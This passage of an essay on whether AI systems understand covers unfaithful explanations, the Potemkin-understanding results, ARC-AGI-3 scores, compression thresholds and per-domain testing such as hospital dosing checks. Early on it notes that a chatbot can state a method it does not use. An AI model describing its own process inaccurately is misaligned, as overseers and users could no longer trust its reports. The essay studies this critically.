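| Chatbot adding two small numbers | Nearly always right | Several partial methods combined | It can state a method, but not necessarily the one it uses |

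The chatbot's entry in the last column is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations. We usually assume that a pupil who explains how to carry a digit adds that way. A language model has read many textbook explanations of carrying, so it could repeat one even if it adds differently.

Requiring a teachable form is too strict as a general condition for understanding. Freeborn points out that people catch balls, play chess and learn languages without deriving anything from stated principles, and counts these abilities as real understanding. The requirement is sensible when the aim is to learn from a system. A biologist who only wants to know how a protein folds can rely on an accurate predictor that explains nothing, but one who wants to know why it folds that way needs more than the prediction.

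The second standard is best for deciding whether to rely on a system, because internal organisation makes competence last. But behaviour can be better evidence of that organisation than Beckmann and Queloz allow. They argue that even broad success can't reveal whether a model uses unifying principles or many separate shortcuts. That is true of tests made up of ordinary cases, but forcing the taxi models to take detours revealed that their maps were incoherent, without anyone inspecting the networks' internals.

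Examining a model's internals has limits too, because a sound mechanism may not control the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies that found a circuit in language models for judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruits, because mechanisms that respond to plausibility overrode the logical one. A researcher who had found only the circuit might have expected the models to reason well.

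### Exams written for people

Most tests that developers quote were written for people or resemble such tests. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what would make it reasonable to draw the same conclusions from a machine's score as from a person's. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and they count one rule as correct and all others as misunderstandings.

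People misunderstand things in only a few ways, which is why short exams work. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. There are about a million ways to sort 20 poems into haikus and non-haikus, but if people make only five kinds of mistake, five well-chosen poems are enough to catch them all. If a system could get any combination of poems wrong, we would have to check all 20.

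Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions about a concept that a person could answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A keystone is also a valid test for a language model if models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong, the researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

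"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models could use concepts they could define. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were marked correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by sorting examples, producing new ones on request, or editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

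| Task | Average failure rate after a correct definition | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting examples (random guessing counts as 100%) | 55% | 47–66% |
| Producing an example | 40% | 23–62% |
| Editing an example | 40% | 29–52% |

The 55% means that the models got about 27% of the sorting examples wrong, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would give a rate of 100%. That is still far too many errors to treat a good definition as proof that a model can use the concept.

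Definitions may not be keystones even for people. Wilkenfeld's fellow student could write out a soundness proof he didn't understand, and students can recite a definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then miss an obvious case of it. Language models have also seen such definitions many times. The experiment therefore shows that explanation is a poor sign of understanding when the explainer could be repeating a source. It gives less reason to distrust the other four signs, which are harder to copy.

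All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current systems may fail much less often. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the failure rates. Until someone checks that a new model's misunderstandings resemble ours, a high exam mark supports a narrower conclusion about the model than about a person, namely that it will do well on more questions of the same kind.

### Brittleness and new puzzles

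In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity researcher David Krakauer argued that the brittleness of AI systems, meaning their "unpredictable errors and lack of robust generalization abilities", was a key sign that the systems lacked understanding. This fits well with Queloz and Beckmann's account, in which the concept of understanding is meant to track competence that carries over to unfamiliar cases.

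The inference still seems right, but one of its premises, that language models usually struggle to discover a new rule on the spot, has become much less true since Beckmann and Queloz stated it in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score from a leading model at release was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the task.

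On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which is sensible for judging which network is better. But the gap is less puzzling on Freeborn's account, which usually attributes understanding to the whole system in use, including the fixed procedures around the network. Those procedures count only if they run automatically and nobody chose them afterwards to make the system look good. If users get the better harness, the 99.9% score describes the system they would rely on.

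Newer evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A new theorem is unlikely to come from memory, and a checked proof is correct whatever produced it, so these proofs are good evidence for the third of the five signs, solving hard new problems. They provide little evidence about how often the model fails or whether its failures follow a pattern, and OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

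So a general claim that AI systems can't handle novelty is no longer a good reason to deny that they understand anything. But success on puzzles and theorems may not carry over to other subjects. A system that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might still give poor advice about an unusual illness, which is the kind of novelty a patient cares about.

### Why a compression score can't be the threshold

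The sufficiency claim lacks a threshold. It would be convenient to set one in bits per character, so that any model that encoded text in fewer bits counted as understanding it.

A fixed threshold for understanding fails because some subjects can be compressed further than others. Someone who knows everything about the weather record still needs 0.469 bits a day to encode it, while someone who recognises the digits of π needs almost none. With a threshold of 0.3 bits per symbol, the first person would not count as understanding the weather. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) give reasons to expect the same problem in real sciences in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*. Living things have many interacting parts at several scales, and they change their behaviour with their surroundings, so a drug that works in a dish may not work in a body. They doubt that short,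 abstract theories could predict such systems well enough to be useful, so if the threshold were based on planetary motion, nobody would count as understanding a cell.

A defender of the compression view could measure how close a system comes to the best possible code for its subject, but only in toy examples, because nobody knows the best possible code for anything else. Even with a known best code, a system could score well by relying on the wrong regularity, which is why Freeborn says that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. He cites networks that classify images by their background or texture.

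Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One classifier uses only the ground. Another uses only the animal and is right 93% of the time. Each has accurate confidence levels. The table shows how many bits each needs per label on the original photographs and on edited ones with the grass and sand swapped.

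| Classifier | Original photographs | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the ground | 0.29 bits | 4.11 bits |
| Looks at the animal | 0.37 bits | 0.37 bits |

With a threshold of 0.3 bits, only the classifier that has learned nothing about animals would pass. When the backgrounds are swapped, it does far worse than guessing, which takes 1 bit. Adding the edited photographs to the data would fix this example, but to choose what to add, we have to know that the background shouldn't matter. That knowledge comes from understanding cows and camels and can't be obtained from a code length.

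Compression can also be measured in different ways. Llama 2 and gzip rank in the opposite order when the length of the model is added to the length of the encoded data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses a third measure, how efficiently a model's internal representations keep what is useful for prediction and discard the rest. Across six families of open models, those closer to the theoretical optimum scored better on six benchmarks, so this measure is informative too. But the paper also reports that models from different families all converge near the optimum, so a threshold there would separate very few of them.

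### One domain at a time

An average score also combines results from subjects that a system may handle very differently. Freeborn expects this unevenness to be normal. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" holds that deep learning systems often acquire real understanding, but usually as a patchwork of methods that each work reliably in a limited area, rather than as a few principles that apply everywhere.

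He gives three reasons. Large networks are flexible enough to fit their data with a patchwork of local methods. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find local methods before general ones. And once the patchwork predicts well, nothing in the ordinary training objective pushes the network to replace it. In the modular addition experiments, weight decay provided that push, and there was a simple rule to find. Freeborn adds that even the network that found the rule shows no grasp of arithmetic beyond that one task.

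A language model can also lose some abilities while keeping others. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied document. Saying only that the model does or doesn't understand would hide this difference.

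We can safely judge a person's understanding from less evidence than we need for a machine. A doctor who explains one diagnosis well probably knows a good deal about related illnesses, because she learned them together and in a similar way. We have much less reason to assume that a machine with one ability also has the related ones.

Judging each domain separately also carries a risk, because anyone can define a domain narrow enough for a system to pass. Even a lookup table would count as understanding a domain that consisted only of the cases it contains. Since we say that a system understands in order to indicate where people can rely on it, the domain should be at least as wide as the range of situations in which someone means to rely on it, including some that the testers didn't foresee.

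Suppose a hospital wants a model to advise on drug doses. Freeborn's test against memorising is to change things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's name or the order of the notes, and see whether the dose stays the same. He presents this only as a necessary condition. A program that always recommended 50 milligrams would pass, so the hospital must also change things that should matter, such as the patient's weight or kidney function, and check that the dose changes correctly. It should also look for patterns in the errors, because a pharmacist can more easily guard against a model that always overdoses small children than against one that fails at random. If the model does well on these checks, the hospital has good grounds to say that it understands dosing, but none yet to say that it understands the patient's disease.

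Freeborn treats understanding a language and understanding the world it describes as separate questions that need different evidence, so a language model's good English doesn't help the hospital decide whether the model understands dosing. To say that it does, we need evidence that something inside the model tracks how drugs behave in the body, and that its advice stays right when only the wording changes.
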